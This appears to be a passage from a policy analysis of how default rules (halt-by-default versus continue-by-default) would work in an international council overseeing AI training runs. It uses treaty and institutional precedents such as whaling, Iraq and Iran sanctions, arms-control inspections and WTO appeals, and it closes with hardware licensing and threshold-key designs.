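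Neither kind of rule is best in general. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) finds that purely lasting and purely annual programmes are both usually inefficient when the parties' priorities change. Sunset clauses, or rules that respond to circumstances, can provide the flexibility they lack. For a council, the choice depends largely on whether B would have accepted an open-ended halt. If so, adding an expiry date gives up some of A's bargaining power with no benefit to A. If not, it gets A a temporary halt instead of none.

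### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, which governments set up under a 1946 treaty, can change its catch limits only with three quarters of the votes cast for or against. In July 1982 its members voted to set the limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, one more than the 24 votes needed.

The decision committed the commission to a comprehensive assessment by 1990, when it would consider setting other limits. But the decision had no expiry date, so the limit would stay at zero until three quarters of the voting members agreed on another number, whatever the assessment found.

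In 1994 the commission accepted its scientists' formula for calculating safe catches. Members decided not to use it until they had also agreed on inspection rules, and they never agreed on any. In 2006 they voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium no longer necessary, but lifting it would have taken 49 votes. In 2018 Japan proposed resuming some commercial whaling and received 27 of the 51 votes it needed, with 41 against.

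The states that most wanted to hunt whales found ways to do so while the moratorium stayed in place. Norway had lodged a formal objection, which the treaty allows, so the moratorium did not bind it. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. Japan withdrew its own objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its fishing rights, then caught whales under an exception for scientific research. It left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. By then the moratorium, which was due for reassessment by 1990, had been in force for 33 years.

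Opponents of whaling see this as a success, because whalers had killed tens of thousands of whales a year in the 1960s and a simple majority could not restart the hunt. The default gave them the outcome they wanted, but it also led Japan to leave. The theory's warning did not apply to the vote itself, since most of the states that voted for the moratorium had no whaling industry and little to fear from a lasting halt. The whaling states had too few votes to block the moratorium. On a council of two, the United States and China would each have an AI industry to protect and a veto.

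### Sanctions on Iraq

The UN Security Council has a default much closer to the one B fears. Its decisions need nine of fifteen votes, with no vote against from any of the five permanent members. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the council banned nearly all trade with Iraq by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining.

After the war, Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. The ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the council agreed that Iraq had done so. Because that agreement was a council decision, any permanent member could veto it and keep the ban in place indefinitely, which lawyers call a reverse veto.

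By the mid-1990s France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, while the United States and Britain refused. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The United States was in effect using the default to pursue a wider aim than the resolution's. B would face the same risk that A would keep an AI halt in force after the danger had passed, to hold back B's developers.

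The council did soften the sanctions. From December 1996 it let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, under a programme that it had to renew about every six months. In December 1999 it offered to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. Each suspension would have lapsed unless the council renewed it, so the United States could have restored the sanctions with its veto. Iraq rejected the offer. The equivalent under halt-by-default is a permission with an expiry date.

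The sanctions ended in May 2003, almost 13 years after they began, once the United States had invaded Iraq and wanted them lifted. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had hidden the destruction and obstructed inspectors, so the council could not easily have known this. A developer that had removed a dangerous ability from its model might have similar trouble proving it, because a council that distrusted the developer could always ask for more proof.

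Partly in reaction to its sanctions on Iraq, the Security Council began to put time limits on some new sanctions. Its May 2000 arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea was for 12 months and lapsed in 2001. But members still accepted some open-ended measures. In 2006 they voted unanimously for the first sanctions on North Korea, which had no end date, even though all five permanent members knew how hard it had been to lift the sanctions on Iraq.

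## What happened when other treaties fixed a default in advance?

Two arms control treaties let international inspectors enter a country that another member suspects of cheating, but they set opposite defaults for when members can't agree. Under one, the inspectors go in unless a council objects, while under the other they stay out unless a council approves.

### Two councils, opposite defaults

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The convention's Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the Executive Council 12 hours to stop the inspection. Stopping it requires "a three-quarter majority of all its members" to consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. The council has 41 members, so it needs 31 votes, and any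 11 members can let an inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it. Masahiko Asada, a lawyer at Kyoto University, points out in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that an absence or abstention in effect counts in favour of inspecting.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a 51-member council. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour within 96 hours of the request, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Once the inspectors are in the country, the default switches to continuing. They report within 25 days, and under the treaty text published by CTBTO, the test ban organisation, "the continuation of the inspection shall be considered approved unless" a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it.

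| Decision | Votes needed | If the council doesn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: stop an inspection before it starts | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Test ban: start an inspection | 30 of 51 | No inspection takes place |
| Test ban: end it after the first report | 26 of 51 | The inspection continues |
| Test ban: let inspectors drill for samples | 26 of 51 | No drilling takes place |
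| Test ban: extend it beyond 60 days | 26 of 51 | The inspection ends |
| Test ban: carry on when the inspectors recommend stopping | 34 of 51 | The inspection ends |

The test ban's drafters chose a separate default for each stage of an inspection, and an AI agreement could do the same for starting, keeping and lifting a halt. If exactly 30 members approve an inspection, the other 21 can't end it after the first report unless five of the original supporters change sides.

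Both treaties also bar the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to inspect. That rule could not work on the MIRI draft's two-member council, because if either the United States or China accused the other, nobody would be left to vote and the default would settle every dispute between them.

### Why the negotiators disagreed

The test ban negotiators called these rules "red light" (inspect unless the council stops it) and "green light" (inspect only if the council approves). UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the names confused some observers, because the red-light rule makes inspections easier.

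The main argument for making inspections easy to start was that the evidence fades quickly. An underground explosion causes aftershocks and can leak radioactive xenon, but neither lasts long. Pakistan replied that a country that hid its test well could make these traces negligible, which it said left less reason to hurry. Iran proposed a red light for the first phase, meaning that an inspection would begin unless three quarters of the council voted to stop it. On a council of 51, 13 members could then have ensured that an inspection began, whereas the final rule requires 30.

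The opponents feared abuse. Israel worried that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. China wanted to require a two-thirds vote, or 34 members, and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, called the issue "make or break". The chairman's draft of June 1996 set the threshold at a simple majority, or 26. The United States would have preferred not to require a vote in advance, but it could accept 26.

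China could not accept a simple majority of 26 votes out of 51 for ordering an inspection. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Beijing counted the likely votes and decided that 30 was the lowest threshold that would stop the United States and its allies from ordering an inspection whatever the evidence. The United States gave way because it wanted China's signature. The treaty had nearly lost one of the five recognised nuclear powers over a difference of four votes. India, which had been told that the text was closed, was furious that the chairman had reopened it for China.

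Negotiators on an AI council with more than two members should expect each government to make a similar calculation, counting its allies before it accepts a default. A leading state with many allies can accept a low threshold for action, while a state with few allies will want a high one.

The test ban treaty's short deadlines would be useful in an AI agreement because they give a suspected state a reason to answer quickly, even though the default favours it. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), the state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the council votes within 96 hours whether or not the state has replied. According to the US analysis, if the state delays, the council may already have approved an inspection that a prompt answer would have prevented.

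### Neither kind of inspection has taken place

The test ban treaty's inspection rules have never applied because the treaty is not in force. It must first be ratified by all 44 states on a list, which includes every state that had nuclear weapons in 1996. Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues (2013), in *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections*, explain that no inspection can happen before then, and count 159 ratifications by June 2013. ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomatic history, reported that eight of the listed states had not ratified the treaty twenty years after the UN adopted it. They included the United States and China, whose dispute over inspections had held up the final draft. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

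The list is a default, under which the treaty stays out of force until every listed state ratifies it. In June 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed a softer one. If some of the required states had not ratified after five years, but at least 75 states had, the treaty would take effect automatically unless one of those 75 asked for a conference, in which case two thirds of the conference could still bring it into force. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the idea, which came days before the deadline for the talks. An AI agreement would have to require ratification by the United States and China, since it would achieve little without them. But each additional required country would give one more government the power to stop any default from ever applying.

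The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force for almost three decades, and its default strongly favours challenge inspections. In 1992 some people expected three or four requests for them a year, but *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (Gade, 2013) reports none in the first 16 years. Gade, a former chief inspector, attributes this to the members' trust in each other.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with what members were saying. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba accused the United States of breaking it at Guantánamo Bay, as Tucker (2002) records in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Neither asked for an inspection. Syria joined in 2013, and in April 2018 a gas attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. Rather than request an inspection, members voted 82 to 24 that June to let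 the convention's organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Greengarden (2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Asada gives four reasons why a government might not ask:

- Inspectors who found nothing might seem to clear a state that was guilty, which would make it harder to act against that state in other ways.
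- The accused state could demand an inspection in return. An American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, which would itself break the convention.
- The request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose intelligence sources.
- The accusation might damage relations with the accused state.

States requested too few inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, and the same could happen with AI. If a halt case opened only when a member asked for one, an American government that suspected a Chinese laboratory might keep quiet to avoid revealing how it knew or inviting a case against an American company. But requests could also be too frequent for AI. A state that requests a chemical inspection gains little from the inspection itself, while a state that opens a halt case under a halt-by-default rule also stops a competitor. Both problems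 are reasons to let the technical body open cases.

Asada also describes less accusatory ways to inspect. In 1989 Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections that would not allege any breach, but developing countries thought them too similar to challenge inspections. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a comparable idea in rules that let its inspectors visit places to resolve inconsistencies in a state's reports. From 1986, European states requesting military inspections of one another had to have a "doubt" about compliance and state their reasons. They dropped both conditions in 1994, probably because requests had become routine. Regular testing of every large training run would likewise spare governments from accusing anyone.

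Even if someone had requested an inspection, the vote might not have been the main obstacle. In 2002, 28 experts worked through a hypothetical case in which the United States asked for an inspection of a chemical plant. In the scenario, the council did not have enough votes to stop the inspection, but getting 30 inspectors to the country was difficult because each flight had only ten free seats.

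The host state would also have had time to prepare. It can keep inspectors waiting for up to 108 hours after they land. If the two sides can't agree on the site's boundary, the host's proposal becomes final. No rule presumes guilt when the council reviews the inspectors' findings. During the negotiations, the United States strongly opposed letting the council decide whether a violation had occurred. The default gets inspectors onto the site, but it does not decide whether there was a violation, as a halt finding would have to.

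### Trade rulings under two rules

Trade disputes come closer to a test of the default, because governments kept the same kind of ruling but reversed what happened when they disagreed about it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in 1948, a panel of experts heard each complaint, but its report took effect only if member governments adopted it by consensus. The losing government could therefore block the report, and it could also hold up the creation of the panel.

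The legal scholar Robert Hudec estimated that, despite having this power, losing governments eventually accepted the results in about 90% of cases. They expected to win other cases and wanted their opponents to accept those rulings. Blocking was more common in the disputes that mattered most to powerful members, such as those over farm trade, and complaints about it grew in the 1980s.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this system in 1995. A panel's report now stands unless one side appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. The same test applies to rulings on appeal, which members must accept "unless the DSB decides by consensus not to adopt" them. (The DSB, or Dispute Settlement Body, consists of all the members.) Since the winner would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor, members have never rejected a report this way.

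The negotiators agreed to automatic rulings as a bargain. The United States brought many of the complaints and was tired of seeing rulings blocked. Other governments wanted it to stop imposing trade penalties based on its own judgement, and automatic rulings gave it less excuse to impose them.

The banana dispute shows the difference most clearly. In 1993 and 1994, two GATT panels ruled against European restrictions on banana imports from Latin America, and the European side blocked both reports. The United States and four Latin American countries brought a new complaint under the WTO rules in 1996. The EU could not stop the WTO from adopting a ruling against it in September 1997, but it did not settle the dispute until December 2009. Under the new default, the losing party could no longer block a ruling, but it could still delay complying.

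If a council of two states used the WTO's rule, a report that a model had reached the trigger would stand unless both states rejected it, so the default would be a halt.

### How an automatic ruling became blockable again

The WTO changed the default for rulings but not for appointments. Its appeals court, the Appellate Body, has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Under the rules, "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", but filling one takes a consensus of the WTO's members. The rules don't specify what happens without a consensus, so the seat stays empty.

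From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment to the Appellate Body, complaining that it had exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. Presidents Trump and Biden both kept up the blockade. In December 2019 the number of members fell from three to one, too few to hear an appeal, and the last member's term ended in November 2020. By 2025 a large group of governments had proposed more than 80 times to start the selection process, and the United States had refused each time.

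This gave losing governments their veto back. Under the WTO's rules, members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court with no judges stays pending indefinitely. Indonesia lost a case over its ban on nickel ore exports in November 2022 and appealed the following month. The United States did the same in January 2023, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. About 30 rulings have been blocked this way. The EU, China, Canada and others set up a substitute arbitration system, but it binds only governments that join, and the United States has not joined.

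The technical body would be the weak point of an AI agreement. Even if its rulings stood unless both the United States and China rejected them, a requirement that both approve its head would let either state prevent rulings by refusing every candidate, without ever voting on a halt. Under continue-by-default, the body could not report a trigger, so training would go on. Under halt-by-default, nobody could certify that a paused run was safe, so it would stay paused.

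Drafters could partly close this gap by keeping the current head in office until a successor takes over, or by naming deputies in advance. Either rule would need a limit, since a state that liked the current head would have a reason to block a successor. Drafters should take the same care with the budget and the list of approved inspectors if members also decide those by consensus.

### When nobody wants to decide

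The European Union lets its executive, the European Commission, decide after some deadlocked votes. Before a company can sell a genetically modified crop or a pesticide ingredient in the EU, the Commission puts a draft decision to a committee of the member states. Approving or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If the committee reaches neither, the draft goes to an appeal committee with the same voting rule. If that committee also deadlocks, the EU regulation on these votes provides: "Where no opinion is delivered, the Commission may adopt the draft implementing act."

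The Commission treats itself as bound to decide, despite the word "may", because the applicant is entitled to an answer. It usually approves the product when the EU's scientific agencies have found no serious problem. The Commission counted 17 such approvals in 2015 and 2016, mostly of genetically modified products.

The EU's vote on the weedkiller glyphosate shows how governments use the rule. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the EU's agencies did not consider it a cancer risk. In November 2023 the appeal committee voted on renewing its licence for ten years, with seventeen states in favour, three against and seven abstaining. The abstaining states, which included Germany, France and Italy, had about 55% of the EU's population, and the supporters had only about 42%. There was therefore no qualified majority either way,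 and the Commission renewed the licence.

Only three governments had openly opposed the weedkiller glyphosate. The others could let it through without supporting it, which suited a government whose farmers wanted it but whose voters did not. In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, complained that governments left the Commission to take decisions they could not make themselves.

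In February 2017 the Commission proposed that the appeal committee count only votes for and against. Under that rule, the committee would have approved glyphosate in 2023, because 17 of the 20 states that took a side, with about 93% of the 20 states' combined population, voted for it. The licence would have been the same, but the governments would have been responsible for it. The Commission also wanted to publish how each state voted. The member states never agreed to the change, perhaps because the existing rule let them avoid blame.

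The default can also produce a result that most governments oppose, and the body required to apply it can stall. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed an insect-resistant maize known as 1507, five supported it and four abstained. Under the weighted voting of the time, that was not enough to reject the maize, so the rules required the Commission to approve it. The Commission held back, although a court had ruled in 2013 that it had already taken too long over the application, which dated from 2001.

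An AI council could hand its deadlocks to the technical body in the same way. Governments that were privately worried about a model, but didn't want to anger its developer's state, would probably abstain and leave the Director-General to order the halt. The Commission can withstand the blame because it is a large institution with its own powers. A technical body that depended on the United States and China for its staff, money and access to models would be much less able to do so, and might hesitate as the Commission did over the maize.

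### A deadline against stalling on the seabed

The rule most like a deadline for AI standards concerns mining the deep ocean floor. The International Seabed Authority, which controls minerals outside national waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, must adopt regulations before large-scale mining can begin. Its 36-member council adopts these regulations by consensus, so a single member can delay them. In the early 1990s, industrial countries that wanted access to the minerals feared that opponents would delay the regulations indefinitely, so the 1994 agreement on seabed mining included a remedy.

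Under that agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining permit can ask the council to finish the regulations, and the council then has two years to do so. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, "it shall none the less consider and provisionally approve such plan of work", relying on the convention and any provisional rules it has adopted.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, invoked the rule in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline of 9 July 2023 passed with no regulations because members still disagreed about environmental standards, inspections and how to share the revenue. But no application was pending then, so the council had nothing to approve.

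Members had spent much of the two years arguing about what the wording meant. Some thought the council had to approve an application, at least provisionally, while others thought the word "consider" left it free to refuse. It was also unclear what conditions a miner would have to meet without regulations. Later that month the council set itself a new, non-binding target of 2025.

It missed that target too, as the council's July 2025 meeting ended without regulations. In April 2025, The Metals Company had already applied to the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine under a 1980 American law. The rule was meant to stop members from stalling, but it had not led to regulations or to a mine approved by the Authority.

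The deadline may even have strengthened the opposition. Few governments had taken a public position on a halt to deep-sea mining before Nauru acted, but by 2025 more than 30 had called for a moratorium or a pause. Other causes, such as new research on deep-sea life, could also explain the increase, but a government that believes mining is unsafe has more reason to organise when the default rule could allow it by a fixed date.

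Suppose an AI agreement gave the council two years to agree on safety standards, after which developers could apply to resume training. A state that wanted training to resume would benefit if the council missed the deadline, because its developers would then face fewer conditions. If the council planned strict standards, that state could block them until the deadline. The seabed rule gave states that sponsor miners the same incentive, though there is little sign that Nauru tried to delay the regulations.

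The drafters could avoid the other problems by settling three points the seabed rule left open: whether the council must approve an application or only consider it, which interim standards apply, and whether the deadline has any effect if nobody has applied by then.

### How far the cases resemble an AI halt

The treaties differ from an AI agreement, and from each other, in how many states vote and how fast they must act.

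| Case | States that vote | Time allowed | Who stalled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspection | 41 | 12 hours | Nobody, because nobody made a request | No inspection by 2020 |
| Test ban inspection | 51 | 96 hours | States that did not ratify | Treaty not in force |
| GATT ruling | All members | No firm limit | Losing governments | About 90% of rulings eventually accepted |
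| WTO ruling | All members (166 in 2025) | 60 days, or 30 after an appeal | The United States, over appointments | Never rejected, but blockable by appeal since 2019 |
| EU approval | 27 | About a month between the two glyphosate votes in 2023 | Abstaining governments, and sometimes the Commission | The Commission usually approves |
| Seabed regulations | 36 | Two years | Members who disagreed over the rules | Deadline missed |

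The chemical weapons rule shows that a default can take effect within hours, at least on paper, when the only decision is whether to allow an inspection. A finding on a training halt is harder to judge. The WTO took about 16 months to reach its banana ruling, and a 100-day training run would finish long before a ruling that slow.

The stakes also differ. A government that loses a trade case loses some exports or pays a penalty, and it will soon be back with another case, since members have brought more than 600 complaints since 1995. This helps explain why losing governments accepted most GATT rulings that they could have blocked. Governments would have much less reason to be so patient with an AI council that rarely ruled. But governments on both sides might take a possible catastrophe more seriously than a tariff and respond faster.

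In a treaty with many members, usually no single government controls the result. An AI council of two would have no neutral majority to outvote a stubborn member, no large group of abstainers, and no one to keep the system going if one state left. The closest match is the WTO's appointments, which one powerful member blocked on its own.

Governments also chose these defaults in their own interests, so the defaults alone can't explain what followed. China accepted the test ban's inspection rule because it expected few inspections. WTO members changed the default for rulings at the same time as they added deadlines, appeals and authorised penalties, any of which could have made governments take rulings more seriously. So even the banana dispute, which had the same defendant under both rules, doesn't completely isolate the default's effect.

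These cases are also unrepresentative. Each drew attention because something went wrong or because governments fought over the wording, while a default that works quietly gives people little to write about. Most EU committee votes, for instance, end in routine approval. Whether the whaling moratorium succeeded depends on who is judging. A handful of cases like these can show ways a default can fail, but not how often defaults do. Oregon's school budgets remain the better evidence that a default changes results.

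## Can a default hold against a state that rejects it?

Under continue-by-default, if the council deadlocks, the developer carries on and no government has to give an order. Halt-by-default works only if the developer's state stops the run or other states can stop it, and the developer's state is often the one that objects. On a council of two, a vote to halt has the support of both governments, including the one that must enforce it, but a halt that follows a deadlock lacks the support of at least one of them.

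A state that rejects a halt can simply let training continue. A worried state can also reject continue-by-default, for example by attacking a data centre, but that is dangerous.

Finke assumes that states won't be able to switch off each other's chips, so he thinks great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, and he isn't sure they will. Wagman wants to make cheating so easy to detect, and so heavily punished, that complying is rational. If secret training is worth 6 units to a state and the others have a 60% chance of detecting it, the penalty must exceed 10 units, since 60% of 10 is 6. An open refusal is certain to be detected, so a penalty of just over 6 would be enough if the other states were willing and able to impose it.

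### How the UN sanctions on Iran returned

In 2025 a default took effect even though two powerful states, Russia and China, openly objected. Ten years earlier, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), so Russia and China had voted for the rule they later rejected.

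The negotiators had worried that if Iran broke the deal, any permanent member could veto new sanctions, as Just Security explains. They wrote a procedure, known as "snapback", that turned the veto around:

1. A state in the deal notifies the council of what it believes is "significant non-performance", which starts a 30-day countdown.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the council's president proposes one.
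3. The council votes. The resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.
4. If the council hasn't adopted the resolution after 30 days, the old sanctions apply again, unless the state that sent the notice has withdrawn it.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution to continue the relief, while a member that wanted the relief to continue had no resolution to veto. According to the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council, John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected in 2015 that this set a precedent for getting around any permanent member's veto, including the United States'. An AI agreement could copy the design by letting training continue until one member objects, then stopping it after 30 days unless the council votes to let it continue.

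France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure on 28 August 2025, before it was due to expire on 18 October. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Several hundred kilograms of this were close to weapons grade, and nobody had accounted for them since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June.

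The three governments offered to delay if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In early September, Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on how to resume inspections. But the agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could check before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out.

On 19 September the council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push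 to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). No member used a veto, because neither resolution came close to nine votes. The council did not vote on whether to impose sanctions.

### Who was entitled to start the countdown?

China, Iran and Russia had already called the European notice "null and void" in a letter of 2 September. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the procedure by siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018 and by keeping some sanctions of their own. Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN argued more generally that a party in breach of an agreement can't use the tools it provides. The three countries also argued that the Europeans had skipped earlier steps for settling disputes. The United Kingdom replied that the procedure required only a notice from a participant that believed there had been a serious breach.

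A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use the procedure two years after leaving the deal. Most council members said it was no longer a participant, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231 gave no one the authority to rule on whether a notice was valid, so the outcome depended on how the other members and UN officials treated the notice.

An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if it let a member open a halt case. The accused state could object that the accuser had itself broken the limits or had not consulted first. Letting the technical body open cases would avoid this problem too. If members can also open them, the agreement should state whether a member in breach keeps its right to complain.

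### A legal default that two powers ignore

Russia's ambassador told the Security Council on 26 September 2025, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia and China maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and that the matter is closed. UN staff disagree and have restored the sanctions list. The European Union reimposed its matching sanctions within two days.

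The UN sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Many governments can apply them without Russia's help, but Russia can still trade with Iran. The United States accuses Russia of breaching the sanctions by supplying attack helicopters in January 2026, according to the American government broadcaster VOA. Separate American sanctions and the war that began in Iran early in 2026 make it hard to tell how much the UN sanctions achieved.

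Russia and China have been more successful at stopping the UN from monitoring the sanctions. The return of the sanctions revived a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report on breaches. The Secretary-General proposed experts for the panel, but the council's members never approved them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). In June 2026 the United States complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that by August the dispute had kept the council from agreeing on who would lead its committees that year. The United States had disabled the WTO's appeals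 court in much the same way, by refusing to fill its seats.

Unlike the sanctions and the committee, the panel's mandate also had an end date, 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Eleven members voted on 17 September to renew the mandate, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal. A veto could stop the UN's experts from monitoring the sanctions, even though it could not stop the sanctions from returning. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions, and by October the United States was seeking a new monitoring body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

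The snapback procedure settled the legal position for most governments and gave them grounds to act, but it did not change the behaviour of the two that rejected it. A halt would be more fragile than sanctions, because Iran still loses its assets in ten countries if ten governments freeze them and two don't, whereas a training run continues if the developer's government refuses to stop it, even when every other government orders it to stop.

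The technical body's mandate would also need the same default as the halt. If the halt continued but the body's inspectors lost their mandate, a state could claim to comply while training in secret.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Hardware could make a halt less dependent on the developer's state. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "offline licensing", along with chips that enforce a ceiling on training operations. In a typical design, an offline licence would work as follows:

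1. The manufacturer builds a secure module into the chip. It holds a counter and the information needed to recognise the licensing authority's digital signature.
2. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the authority. The chip itself doesn't need an internet connection.
3. The authority checks how the owner is using the chip and signs a licence containing that number and an allowance, such as 14 days of use or a fixed count of operations.
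4. The chip checks the signature and the number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence or one issued for another chip.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

A chip with a kill switch runs until it receives an order to stop, so its owner might defeat the switch by unplugging the network cable. That would not help against a licence that expires, because the chip stops by default unless the licence is renewed.

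Parts of this system already exist. Nvidia's data-centre chips check that their built-in software carries the company's signature, and they can prove to a remote customer which software they are running. These features protect customers' data but don't let a government stop a training run. Licensing by governments is still a proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues conceded in September 2025 that mechanisms that require hardware changes were not ready to deploy. In July 2026, Finke still only hoped that states would build infrastructure to enforce an agreement.

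An earlier attempt to restrict chips failed. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card that halved its speed when it detected Ethereum mining, so that cryptocurrency miners would leave the cards for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had programs that bypassed it on most of the affected cards. A lock designed for an arms control agreement would be much harder to break, but the state trying to break it would have the chips in its own buildings and far more money than the miners had.

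A licence would also work only on chips built to require one. The chips already in data centres would keep running without one until they wore out or became obsolete, which takes several years. China would have to build the same lock into its own chips, and inspectors would have to check that it had done so.

### Keys that several states must release

If one country's officials issued every licence, other countries would not accept the system. Threshold signing divides the power to sign among several holders, so a licence is valid only if enough of them cooperate. The internet's address system uses a related safeguard. At regular ceremonies to approve the signatures that protect the top of the system, at least three of seven designated people must bring the means to unlock the equipment.

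The number of keys required determines the default, as the number of votes does on the council.

| Keys needed for a licence | Who can stop training | Who can keep it going | Effect of one lost key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the American and the Chinese key | Either state | Both states together | Training stops in both countries |
| Either key | Both states together | Either state | None |
| Two of three, with the technical body holding the third | Any two holders | Any two holders | The other two must agree |

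If both keys are necessary, a deadlock leaves one signature missing, and the chips stop when their licences run out, without any order from the developer's state.

This also means training can stop by accident. In December 2018 tens of millions of people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day because a digital certificate had expired in equipment on O2's network. In February 2020 the internet's key-signing ceremony had to wait several days because a safe would not open. The wait did no harm because the team was preparing signatures well ahead.

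Short licences stop training sooner after a state refuses to renew, but they make accidental stops more likely. If each renewal has a 1% chance of failing by mistake, a year of 14-day licences (26 renewals) has a 23% chance of at least one accidental stop. A year of 90-day licences (four renewals) has a 4% chance, but a halt could take up to 90 days to start. In that time, a developer could complete most of a 100-day training run. Holders could issue the next licence a week early to leave time to fix mistakes.

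Theft and sabotage are also risks. A thief who copied enough keys could issue false licences and train in secret, and a saboteur who destroyed one could stop training in every country that needed it. Requiring more keys makes a licence harder to forge but easier to block. Spare copies protect against loss but give thieves more to steal.

A key holder could also use the lock for coercion. If licences covered everything a chip does, the state holding the keys could threaten to shut down another country's banks and hospitals during a trade dispute. China takes this possibility seriously. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

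Licensing only large groups of linked chips would limit a key holder's leverage, since a hospital doesn't need thousands of chips working together. A state could still block a company's training run to extract concessions. In wartime, neither government would want the other to control its most powerful computers, so both would have a strong reason to keep some unlicensed chips in reserve.

### Leaving the agreement

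A state that rejects a default can also withdraw from the agreement. Iranian officials warned in 2025 that Iran could leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if sanctions returned, according to Security Council Report. Most arms control treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period, which varies widely between treaties.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 3 months | North Korea |
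| Biological weapons | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-ballistic missiles | 6 months | The United States, which left in 2002 |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | 12 months | Nobody |
| Paris climate agreement | 12 months, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Washington naval limits | 2 years | Japan, in 1934 |

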